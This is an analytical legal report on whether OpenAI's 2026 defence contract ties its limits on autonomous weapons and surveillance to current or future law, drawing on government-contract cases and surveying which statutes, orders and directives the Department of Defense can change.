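The US government has often argued with its contractors about rules that changed after they signed a contract. Three of these disputes show how much the outcome depends on the contract's wording.

In the early 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loan associations (thrifts) failed, and the federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close all the insolvent ones. Regulators persuaded healthy thrifts to take over failing ones by offering favorable accounting. Suppose a failing thrift owed depositors $100 million and had assets worth $80 million. The buyer could record the missing $20 million as an asset called goodwill, count it toward the capital reserves that regulators required, and write it off over up to 40 years. Without this treatment, most of the merged thrifts would have been insolvent by federal standards from the start. In 1989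 Congress passed a statute that excluded this goodwill from core capital, except for an allowance that ended by 1995, and the new regulator promptly issued matching regulations.

When three thrifts sued the government in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court did not excuse them from the new statute. Justice Souter's lead opinion accepted that the statute barred the government from honoring its agreements, but concluded that the government owed damages because the contracts had placed the risk of regulatory change on it. Seven justices, divided among three opinions, rejected the government's defenses, according to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*.

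At least one of the contracts also required the thrift to comply with "all applicable statutes, regulations, orders of, and restrictions imposed by the United States". Howard and Versweyveld say the Court read this as a duty to obey future laws. If so, the thrift's duty to comply changed with the law, while the government's separate promise about accounting, in the same contract, kept its monetary value.

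The dispute in Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States, which the Supreme Court decided in 2000, turned on the wording of a lease. Two companies had paid the government $156 million for rights to explore for oil off North Carolina, subject to further permits. The leases were nearly identical to one that the Federal Circuit's *Century Exploration New Orleans, LLC v. United States* (2014) sets out. That lease is subject to:

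- the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the statute on offshore leasing;
- regulations under that Act that already existed when the lease took effect;
- future regulations under that Act to prevent waste and conserve natural resources;
- "all other applicable statutes and regulations".

In 1990 Congress passed the Outer Banks Protection Act, which imposed new requirements, and the Interior Department cited it to explain a delay in approving the companies' plans. The government could defend the delay if the phrase "all other applicable statutes" in the leases included a statute passed after the leases began, but the Supreme Court held that it did not. Because the leases mentioned certain future regulations, the Court read the general phrase to cover only statutes and regulations that already existed. The companies had accepted the risk of new regulations under the offshore leasing act, but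 not of new statutes, or even of amendments to that act.

The government also argued that it could have imposed the same delay under the older act, but the argument failed because the Interior Department had relied on the new one. The Court concluded that the government "broke its promise" and "must give the companies their money back", as quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Mobil Oil Exploration and Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States*. The appeals court then affirmed the judgments in the companies' favor, according to the Justice Department's *Mobil Oil v. United States*, a brief from a later stage of the case.

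In the 2014 case, the same lease wording helped the government. Century Exploration and a partner had paid more than $23 million for a Gulf of Mexico lease that took effect in August 2008. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the Interior Department issued a notice that changed how companies had to estimate the worst possible spill. One change required Century to assume that oil would flow for 120 days instead of 30. Its estimate rose from 1,500 to 142,977 barrels a day, and the bond it had to post rose from $35 million to $150 million.

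Century argued that the change really came under the Oil Pollution Act, because the method of calculation came from a regulation under that act. The Federal Circuit rejected this argument because the notice relied on a regulation under the offshore leasing act and changed the estimate only for that act's purposes. The companies had agreed to accept future regulations of that kind, and they recovered nothing. The Supreme Court left the ruling in place when it declined to hear the case in *Century Exploration New Orleans, LLC v. United States* (2015).

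Century also invoked the duty of good faith that the law implies in every contract. The court answered that this duty cannot forbid what the contract expressly allows, but it quoted an earlier ruling under which the government may be liable if it designs a later action specifically to take back what the other side bargained for. A vendor that agrees to follow "Department policy" as it changes over time would probably get the same answer as Century. To use the exception, the vendor would have to show that the Department revised its policy to escape the contract, which would be difficult if the revision applied to the whole military.

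The case also shows that an agency can change the effect of a rule without editing its text. The Interior Department left the pollution regulation as written but issued a notice changing how companies had to apply the regulation's method under the offshore leasing act. So a vendor that ties its contract to one version of a directive may also need to specify which version of the official guidance on reading it applies.

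### Can a later law undo the promise?

Howard and Versweyveld argue that OpenAI's claim fails regardless of what the company intended. In their view, the phrase "lawful purposes" is "inherently ambulatory" ("ambulatory" is the lawyers' term for what this report calls a moving reference). They rely heavily on cases in which a later law overrode an existing contract.

Howard and Versweyveld's main example is Louisville and Nashville Railroad v. Mottley, a 1911 Supreme Court case. In 1871 the railroad had given the Mottleys free passes for life to settle a claim for injuries. In 1906 Congress prohibited free passes, and the railroad stopped honoring theirs. The Court refused to enforce the agreement because a contract that was valid when made cannot oblige someone to do what the law now forbids. Howard and Versweyveld infer that a court must judge whether a contract is lawful by the law in force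 when the parties perform it, not when they sign it.

They are right about laws that become stricter. If Congress banned a military use of AI next year, the Department could not defend that use by pointing to the contract. But OpenAI's critics fear that a rule will become looser and give the Department more freedom. Suppose Congress in 1906 had repealed a requirement to issue free passes, without prohibiting them. The railroad could legally have kept its promise, and nothing in Mottley would have excused it from doing so. Similarly, if the Department promises a supplier that it will test weapons to the current standard and later relaxes its testing rules, no law stops it from keeping that promise. Mottley would matter only if a new law forbade the Department to keep it.

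Howard and Versweyveld also argue that the government cannot contract away its power to legislate. They cite Stone v. Mississippi (1879), in which a lottery company claimed that its charter protected it from a later ban on lotteries, and Boston Beer Co. v. Massachusetts (1877), in which a brewer made a similar claim. Both companies lost, but each was trying to use a contract to avoid a later prohibition. A promise by the Department to use one company's model narrowly does not exempt anyone from a law. Congress could still permit, require or ban autonomous weapons, and the Department could still build them with another supplier's software.

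They reply that the Department would be unlikely to support legislation that contradicts its own contract, so the contract would in practice keep the law as it is. This prediction about lobbying is not very persuasive, because the Department can ask Congress for wider powers without planning to use them through OpenAI. Even if the Department did not ask, Congress could still change the law.

Winstar gives less support than they suggest to their view that courts should presume a clause freezing the law to be invalid when the government is a party. The government lost that case. Justice Scalia did write that governments do not ordinarily agree to curtail their legislative powers, which is a good reason not to find such a promise in vague words. But Justice Souter wrote, in a passage they also quote, that a contract that adjusts the risk of legislative change "does not strip the Government of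 its legislative sovereignty". That is a reason to enforce such a contract, at least by awarding damages.

They raise another obstacle, the sovereign acts doctrine, under which the government is not liable when its public and general acts affect its own contracts. The doctrine makes most sense when a general law prevents the government from doing what it promised. A looser directive would not prevent the Department from doing anything. If the Department then used OpenAI's model in a way the contract still prohibited, OpenAI would be complaining about that use, not the directive. The defense would therefore be weak, although no court has ruled on a contract of this kind.

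International investment agreements often contain a stabilization (or "freezing") clause, under which only the law in force at signing governs the deal. Howard and Versweyveld reason that no one would need such clauses if a plain reference to "applicable law" already meant the law at signing. This is a fair point, but similar reasoning supports the opposite reading. Drafters also write "as amended from time to time", which would be unnecessary if every plain reference already included later amendments. And in Mobil Oil, the Supreme Court read "all other applicable statutes and regulations" as covering only existing ones. There seems to be no fixed rule for the word "applicable", so a court has to look at the rest of the contract.

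So the Department could have made an enforceable promise to follow the standards as they stood in February 2026, but whether it did depends on the contract's wording.

### What the published words support

Most of those words suggest that the contract refers to the law as it changes over time. A permission to use a system for "all lawful purposes" naturally means purposes that are lawful when the customer pursues them. The restriction on weapons applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Both the present tense and "in any case" point to a check at the time of each use. A drafter who wanted to keep the rules of February 2026 would more naturally have written "required on the date of this agreement".

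The only dates in the surveillance paragraph are the years in the names of statutes. Congress has amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 many times, and presumably no one thinks the Department promised to follow the original wording. The year in its name identifies the act. The paragraph also refers to "applicable DoD directives" without a date. The parties could easily have added a date in the amendment of 2 March, but the two sentences that OpenAI published refer only to "applicable laws".

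Tillipman is more cautious than Howard and Versweyveld about the dated citation of Directive 3000.09. In Washington Technology, she writes that the date suggests the contract refers to a particular version of the directive, but that this is "not conclusive without seeing the incorporation language". She wants to know whether the full agreement refers to the authorities "as in effect on" a certain date or follows them as they change. If it fixes them, she considers that a real restriction that could hold the Department to the older standards even after Congress amended the surveillance act or the Department revised the directive.

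Her caution is justified, because OpenAI has published only extracts and the government has blacked out much of the rest. But even the most generous reading of the date gives OpenAI limited help, because the date appears in the sentence on testing, while the restriction on directing weapons is in the sentence before it and refers to "Department policy" without a date. The reasoning in Mobil Oil further weakens OpenAI's position. In that case, the express mention of future regulations in one part of a clause showed that another part covered only existing law. Similarly, the express date on one reference in OpenAI's contract suggests that the parties knew how to date a reference and chose not to date the others. The published text therefore gives some support to OpenAI's claim about testing standards, very little to its claim about human control, and none to its claim about surveillance law.

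OpenAI's explanation does not settle which version of the law the contract refers to. Someone on X asked Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether the Department interprets "applicable law" as the law at signing. Howard and Versweyveld quote her as replying that "we intended it to mean" the law applicable when the contract is signed. Her reply gives OpenAI's intention, not the Department's interpretation. As Beacon Point found, one side's statement that it wants a term in a contract does not make that term part of the contract.

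An anonymous post on Astral Codex Ten reports that a national security lawyer, asked about Mulligan's interpretation, was very skeptical that the contract would keep forbidding the same activities after a change in the law. The post also notes that if the directive loosens, the dated sentence might still forbid a use that the opening permission for "all lawful purposes" allows, and suggests that later clauses do not automatically override the first. A court would have some reason to prefer the dated sentence, since specific terms usually prevail over general ones, but a careful drafter would resolve the conflict in the contract.

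### How drafters fix a date

Companies about to spend heavily on a mine or a pipeline ask for stabilization clauses to protect them if the host government later raises their taxes or tightens the rules. The experts whom Howard and Versweyveld consulted had never seen such a clause in US government procurement. An AI vendor needs a narrower promise, that the government will keep following an old standard when it uses the vendor's product, even if the law changes.

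Loan agreements offer a closer model. Lenders often require a borrower to keep its debts below some multiple of its earnings, and the contract has to specify which accounting rules to use. Suppose the limit is 3, and a company has debts of $280 million and earnings of $100 million, for a ratio of 2.8. A new accounting standard then counts another $40 million of long-term rent obligations as debt. The ratio rises to 3.2, and the company is in breach without borrowing any more money. With a fixed-date reference, the ratio stays at 2.8. Bankers call this "frozen GAAP", after the generally accepted accounting principles used in the United States. A moving reference spares the company from preparing its accounts under both sets of rules, so some agreements use current rules but let either side reopen negotiations over the limit when the rules change.

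The thrifts in Winstar had a similar reason to want their accounting terms in writing. In 1983 the US accounting standards body barred thrifts from writing off goodwill more slowly than they recorded gains on acquired loans. That difference in timing had produced much of the paper profit in these mergers. The Supreme Court observed that buyers who depended on treatment that departed from the general standards had every reason to get the regulators' agreement to it.

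English commercial leases resemble the AI case most closely, because they restrict how a customer uses something that belongs to someone else. Planning law in England sorts buildings into classes by use, and an owner can generally change the use within a class without planning permission. Many leases borrow these classes to define what a tenant may do. In September 2020 the government merged several of them, putting shops, restaurants, offices and gyms into a single class. Suppose a lease from 2015 limits the tenant to the old class for shops. If the lease refers to the classes as they stood in 2015, the tenant still has to run a shop, but if it refers to the classes as they change, the tenant may be able to turn the shop into a gym without asking the landlord.

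The first version of the lease does not restrain the government's power to write planning rules. The rules became looser, but the tenant is still bound by a narrower private promise. A promise by the Department to follow the 2023 directive when it uses OpenAI's model would work in the same way, except that the Department issues the directive itself, whereas the tenant cannot rewrite planning law.

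A clause that fixed the directive for an AI vendor might read:

> When using the model in any weapon system, the customer shall comply with Directive 3000.09 as in force on 25 January 2023. The text in Exhibit A is incorporated by reference. No later amendment, waiver, repeal or official interpretation changes this duty. This clause prevails over the permission to use the model for all lawful purposes.

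The exhibit preserves the text and makes clear which document the parties mean. "Shall comply" and "incorporated by reference" make that text a term of the contract. The third sentence covers waivers because the Department can set aside some of its own requirements without amending them, and it covers interpretations because of what happened to Century Exploration. The last sentence resolves the conflict with the general permission. None of this is unusual. Anthropic's terms for federal buyers already attach the usage policy in force on an order's start date, although that policy is the vendor's own document.

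A fixed text can go out of date. If the 2023 testing rules prove unsuitable for newer models, the Department would have to run two sets of tests or ask OpenAI to change the contract. A fixed-date reference would also preserve any exceptions in the old text, and if the Department later adopts better safeguards, the contract will not require them. A vendor could ask for whichever version is stricter, the one in force at signing or the one in force at the time of use. The clause would then forbid the part of A that lies in either U(s) or U(t). This adds no more constraint than the fixed-date clause, but it makes a breach of the newer rules a breach of contract as well.

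### If the directive loosens in year two

Suppose that in 2027, the second year of OpenAI's agreement, the Department reissues Directive 3000.09 with looser testing rules. The 2023 version, as the contract describes it, requires tests to ensure that a system works as intended in realistic environments. The new version lets a commander deploy a small interceptor drone after computer simulations alone. A unit has run only the simulations and wants to use OpenAI's model in the drone, and no statute forbids it. Leaving aside OpenAI's technical controls, whether the unit may use the model depends on how a court reads the contract's sentence that cites the directive by date.

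| Reading of the dated sentence | Simulation-only deployment in 2026 | The same deployment in 2027 | If the Department had tightened the directive instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving reference | Breaches the directive and the contract | Breaches neither | The contract also becomes stricter |
| Fixed-date reference | Breaches the directive and the contract | Breaches only the contract | The contract stays the same, but the directive requires more |
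| Statement of fact | Breaches only the directive | Breaches neither | The contract requires nothing, but the directive requires more |

Only the fixed-date reading adds a constraint in 2027. Even under that reading, the Department could run the older tests, use another company's model in the drone, or ask OpenAI to amend the contract. It could also apply the new directive to every weapon that does not use OpenAI's model.

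A moving reference and a statement of fact lead to the same result in 2027 but not in 2026. Before the change, under a moving reference, OpenAI can complain that the Department breached the contract if the Department ignores its own directive. Under a statement of fact, OpenAI can do so only if it can show that an internal policy counts as "applicable law" or as one of the "well-established safety and oversight protocols" in the opening sentence.

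OpenAI could also argue that the sentence itself imposes a testing duty. The simulation-only deployment would then breach the contract in 2027 whatever had happened to the directive, because the contract requires testing for "realistic environments". The Department would probably answer that "Per DoD Directive 3000.09" limits the duty to whatever the directive requires. For testing, OpenAI's argument here seems stronger than the one from the date, because it relies on words in the contract and not on a document that may be outside it.

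Suppose the 2023 policy also required a person to control this type of drone, and the 2027 version drops that requirement. The restriction on independently directing weapons applies only where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control", so on the natural reading it ends when the requirement does. The date in the contract's next sentence does not keep the restriction in force. A drone that had passed every test in the 2023 directive could then select and attack targets without a person in control, and OpenAI would have no ground to object under the published sentences on weapons.

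## What the cited rules forbid, and who can change them

Most of the legal references in OpenAI's agreement seem to follow the law as it changes, so the agreement restricts the Department only as much as the cited rules do at the time of use. Those rules differ in how much they forbid and how hard they are to change. Changing the Fourth Amendment requires ratification by 38 states, while the Department can reissue its weapons directive on its own.

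### Whether a person must approve each strike

The law of war applies to every weapon, and Congress has passed general laws on the use of armed force. But the anonymous writers on Astral Codex Ten knew of no statute that specifically regulates autonomous weapons. The main rule is therefore the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires the Department to design such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

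The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government called it "a flexible term" in a 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and said its meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. The phrase dates from the directive's first version, in 2012. The think tank CNAS (2023), in its annotations to the new text, thought that changing the phrase would have been very significant because it is central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw keeping it as a missed opportunity to clear up an old ambiguity.

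According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of sea, concludes that only enemy warships are in it, and releases a weapon to find and attack ships there for six hours. The commander has exercised judgment over the use of force, arguably at an appropriate level, even though nobody approves the individual shots.

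The directive's definitions confirm that it has no general rule requiring a person to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Requiring approval for every strike would ban all such weapons, but the directive sets out a procedure for developing and fielding them. US policy does not prohibit them, despite some news reports to the contrary.

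The directive comes closest to such a duty for semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only targets that an operator has selected. Commanders need specific approval to use these weapons autonomously. But the operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and let the weapon time its own shots. Operators can also select targets with little scrutiny. Laperruque cites Israel's Lavender system, whose users spent less than a minute on each AI-generated target and said they added nothing but a stamp of approval.

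OpenAI's clause on weapons applies only where a rule "requires human control". The directive mostly requires human judgment rather than control, and mentions operator control over the choice of targets only when it defines semi-autonomous weapons. So the clause probably stops OpenAI's model from choosing targets in a weapon that the Department has cleared only for semi-autonomous use, until senior officials approve an autonomous mode.

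### The senior review, its exemptions and the waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. They check, among other things, that the design limits attacks to the time and area the commander intends and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering, and the reviewers require test results where they previously accepted plans.

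Suppose the Army wants a drone that attacks tanks. If an operator sends it against a particular formation, the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model within a 20-kilometer square is autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a specific target group under the directive. The two drones could have identical hardware and nearly identical software.

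Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review, provided they target only equipment. These are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, supervised systems that protect deployed drones and unmanned vessels, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force. An autonomous weapon that targets people therefore needs the review unless the Department waives it.

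For a language model, the limits on the directive's scope probably matter more than these exemptions. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems. A model could therefore run an entire cyberattack without being covered. A model that reads intelligence reports and ranks targets for officers is not obviously a weapon system, although its ranking may determine whom the officers attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for treating the software-run "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. CSIS thinks this would require a new definition, which suggests that the present one does not clearly cover such software.

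The directive also binds only the Department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, notes that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or autonomous weapons in law enforcement and border control.

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver covers the two rounds of approval and the checks that go with them. The waiver paragraph does not mention the separate requirements for testing and human judgment, so a unit with a waiver would still have to test its weapon.

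Outsiders can hardly tell how strictly the Department applies the review. In 2023 a spokesperson said the Department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required more information for itself. One statute requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, and another requires the Department to notify Congress of any waiver. Because these duties are set by statute, the Department cannot drop them by rewriting the directive.

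### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS, and more than ten years passed between its first version and the 2023 reissue. A vendor whose contract follows "Department policy" therefore has to expect the policy to change during the contract, perhaps more than once.

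A revision need not loosen the rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to adopt AI faster while keeping deployed systems robust, steerable and controllable. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of fully rewriting them. There is a good case for an update, because the 2023 categories are a poor fit for software that only recommends targets.

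The deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Department would protect American and allied troops if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) also reported his concern about the "compressed" schedule. The concern was practical, because troops operate near these weapons and a poorly tested one endangers the side that uses it.

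The 90 days ended on 3 September, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* likewise put the due date in early September. It is unclear whether the Department has issued a new version. On 2 December, Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* described the Department's plans for drone warfare without mentioning a new version, but the article is about a new military command and does not discuss the directive.

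If the Department has changed the directive, the law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days, describe the change and explain the reasons for it. Notice of a revision issued on the day of the deadline was due by early October. This requirement helps Congress respond to a revision but does not let the committees block it.

The memo that Vincent obtained gives another example of how the Department can act without new legislation. The Department wants its Autonomous Warfare Command working by October 2027, but a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. If Congress does not pass the legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

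### What the surveillance rules restrict

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the government usually needs a warrant to search a home or listen to a phone call. The amendment mainly restricts how the government gets information. Once an agency holds information lawfully, it places far fewer limits on analyzing that information, whether an officer or a model does the analysis.

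Changing the text of the amendment takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But the Supreme Court can change what it means in practice, and until a court rules, government lawyers decide how to interpret it. Laperruque recalls the secret Justice Department memos of 2001 that declared dragnet surveillance of Americans legal. Officials treated the memos as law for years before the department withdrew them as unsound. Astral Codex Ten recounts that many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the warrantless collection that President George W. Bush had authorized.

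The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) requires the government to get a special court's approval before it wiretaps someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, generally by showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies target foreigners abroad without an individual court order, even when the foreigners are talking to Americans. The agencies may keep those conversations and search them later under procedures that the court reviews. The same procedures apply whether an analyst or an AI model searches or summarizes the conversations, but FISA has no general ban on using AI for this work.

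Only Congress can amend FISA, and it has renewed section 702, which it passed with expiry dates, several times. Government lawyers can also stretch the statute's meaning without an amendment. For about a decade, the government collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under section 215, which covered business records "relevant" to an investigation. The FISA court accepted that practically all calls were relevant. In 2015, two years after a leak exposed the program, a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorized it, and Congress ended it within a month. An AI contract that followed "applicable law" would have permitted analysis of the records for as long as the government's reading prevailed.

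The National Security Act of 1947 is listed as a safeguard, but it mostly organizes the government. It created the CIA and the National Security Council, and as amended it requires the president to approve covert actions and the executive branch to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed. These duties hardly limit what the Department may ask a language model to do.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers much of the intelligence work that FISA does not, especially collection abroad. It allows agencies to collect information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved, and it requires them to use the least intrusive technique feasible inside the United States or against Americans abroad. A program aimed at foreigners can still collect a great deal of information about Americans. Laperruque lists several programs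 under the order that gathered data on millions of people.

The president can amend the order with a signature and may not even need to publish the change. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it. If that view is right, the public text of the order may not show which rules apply.

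### How the Department defines "collection"

Manual 5240.01 contains the Department's detailed procedures for intelligence work that involves Americans. Some of its protections start when information counts as "collected". Under rules from 1982, electronic data counted as collected only after the Department had processed it into intelligible form, so an agency could store millions of messages and maintain that it had not collected them.

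The 2016 manual is stricter because it treats information as collected when an intelligence component receives it, whether or not the component keeps it. Astral Codex Ten claims that the government reserves the word "collecting" for searching its databases, and points to a director of national intelligence who denied under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. That claim fits the older usage better than the 2016 definition. The revision also shows that an internal rule can become stricter.

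The new definition still has exceptions, such as a web page that an employee views without copying, saving or using it. A model that reads a page and puts its contents in a report has presumably used it, but the manual predates such models. The definition also excludes information passed on by another intelligence agency, so a component can hold data about Americans that it did not "collect" in the manual's terms.

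Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that the published contract terms do not stop the Department from changing its policies (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). However, the Department cannot change these procedures alone, because the executive order requires the attorney general to approve them after consulting the director of national intelligence. This requirement guards against a hasty change by one department, but it is a weaker check on the president, who appoints all the officials involved.

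The manual covers only the Department's intelligence components, and OpenAI says it does not serve the Department's intelligence agencies. For the rest of the Department, an older directive restricts gathering information about civilians with no connection to the military. The Department adopted the first version of this directive in 1971, after a scandal over Army spying on protesters, and can revise it on its own.

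The same work can also fall under different rules depending on whom it supports. Title 10 of the US Code governs military operations, while Title 50 governs most intelligence work. Nolan reports that OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the contract does not cover Title 50 work by the intelligence community, but legal scholars find the distinction between Title 10 and Title 50 work increasingly unclear. For example, a military unit planning an operation may analyze the same location records as an intelligence agency.

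### Why buying personal data is largely lawful

Suppose the Department wants to know where a hundred thousand Americans have been over the past month. If it orders a phone company to hand over their location records, it faces the limit set by *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court case. Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records without a warrant, and the Court held that this was a search that required one.

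If a data broker sells the Department similar records from phone apps, the government holds that no search takes place, because nobody compelled the seller. *Carpenter* does not settle the question, because the Court called its decision narrow and expressly did not address collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the case as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data. According to Laperruque, the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for such purchases.

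The statutes also leave the government room to buy data. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process. It does not cover most data brokers, and it lets the companies share some records with private buyers, who can resell them. FISA covers interception and certain other ways of acquiring information, but not ordinary purchases. The Department's manual goes further and treats information that anyone can buy as "publicly available". An intelligence component may deliberately collect such information about Americans if it reasonably believes that an authorized mission requires it.

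The manual does require officials to consider whether the amount or sensitivity of the data calls for special approval. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept American location data in a separate database and reported in 2021 that it had allowed searches of that database only five times in two and a half years. This suggests that internal rules can limit a practice that no court has restricted, though the agency set that limit itself and could raise it.

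A data purchase aimed at foreigners can still include many Americans. The military's Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if 1% of them were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, even if no one deliberately targeted them.

Before capable AI, the work required to analyze messages gave people some protection. As Astral Codex Ten points out, nobody could read every message sent in a month to find the few about a certain dissident, and searching for the dissident's name would miss messages that did not mention it. A model can read them all and could give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

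In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate did not vote on it. That same month, Congress prohibited brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries, but the law does not prevent sales to the US government.

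NSPM-11 adds little protection either. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* quotes its ban on using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Like OpenAI's original surveillance clause, this ban is tied to existing law, so it does not cover a lawful purchase that the right official has authorized. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the memorandum as a whole, dismissing the memorandum's references to civil liberties and privacy law as "lip service".

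### Soldiers and police work

The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or a statute expressly authorizes it. Courts mostly ask whether soldiers took a direct part in policing, for instance by searching or arresting people. Soldiers at a checkpoint who let a model decide whom to detain would probably violate the Act, because they would still be doing the detaining. The Act is less of an obstacle if the military uses the model to analyze footage from its own drones and sends the results to the police, because another statute allows the military to share information it gathers in the normal course of training or operations.

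The Posse Comitatus Act has broad exceptions. Under the Insurrection Act, the president can send troops to suppress a rebellion or enforce federal law when the ordinary authorities cannot, as President George H. W. Bush did during the 1992 Los Angeles riots. The Posse Comitatus Act also does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command. Only Congress can amend the Posse Comitatus Act, but a president who finds that an exception applies can make an otherwise forbidden use lawful within a day.

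Courts enforce the Act, but slowly. Troops arrived in Los Angeles in June 2025. In September, a federal judge ruled that the administration had illegally used them for law enforcement, but an appeals court put the order on hold within days. Prosecutions under the Act are very rare.

### Who can change each rule

The table lists the authorities in the published agreement, from the Constitution down to internal policy. The times are rough estimates, except for the 90 days the president set for the weapons directive.

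| Authority | Main restriction | What it leaves open for AI | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches and seizures | Most analysis of lawfully held data | Congress and 38 states; courts can reinterpret it | Years |
| FISA | Intelligence wiretaps in the United States without legal authority | Analysis of purchased data and, within procedures, of intercepted messages | Congress | Months or years |
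| National Security Act | Covert action without the president's approval | Nearly all analysis | Congress | Months or years |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Using troops to enforce civilian law | Sharing information with police; uses under an exception | Congress; the president can invoke some exceptions | Months or years; a day for an exception |
| Executive Order 12333 | Collecting information about Americans outside approved procedures | Incidental collection and purchases | The president | A day |
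| Department intelligence procedures | Collecting Americans' information without a listed ground and an authorized mission | Use of "publicly available" data, including data for sale | The secretary of defense, with the attorney general's approval | Weeks or months |
| Directive 3000.09 | Fielding autonomous weapons without testing and, for many, senior approval | Approved autonomous weapons, cyber operations and non-weapon software | The Department | 90 days under the 2026 order; less for a waiver |

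Critics are right mainly about weapons when they say the Department can change the agreement's limits whenever it wants. The Department cannot change five of the seven authorities, and it needs the attorney general's approval to change a sixth. A secretary who ignored FISA could face criminal penalties as well as a claim for breach of contract. But the rules that are hardest to change do not cover the uses that worried Anthropic most. Neither the Constitution nor any of the listed statutes specifically restricts autonomous weapons, and none clearly forbids analyzing purchased data.

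The Department can also fairly argue that internal rules have force. Directive 3000.09 gives several senior officials a veto, requires legal reviews, and obliges commanders to use each weapon as its approval allows. An officer who dislikes these requirements cannot rewrite the directive. Such a rule can restrain most people in an organization even though those at the top can change it, but it gives a vendor little protection if the top officials want to change it.

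Another argument for letting the government set these rules is that voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not the head of an AI company. This argument is strongest for statutes, which elected legislators debate and pass. It is weaker for a directive that officials revise in 90 days, although those officials answer to an elected president. A military that buys from eight vendors would also struggle to follow eight different policies on the use of force.

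### Proposals to put the weapons policy into statute

Congress could move the weapons rules out of the Department's control, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to do much of that. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the committee's draft of the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which the panel finished on 10 June. The draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would write the directive's review process and its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

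The draft is more specific than the directive in several respects. Covered systems would need human supervision, a way to stop an attack, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how they selected their targets. The Department would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Much of this comes from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and parts come from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the aim of Kelly's provision as keeping humans in authority over lethal force.

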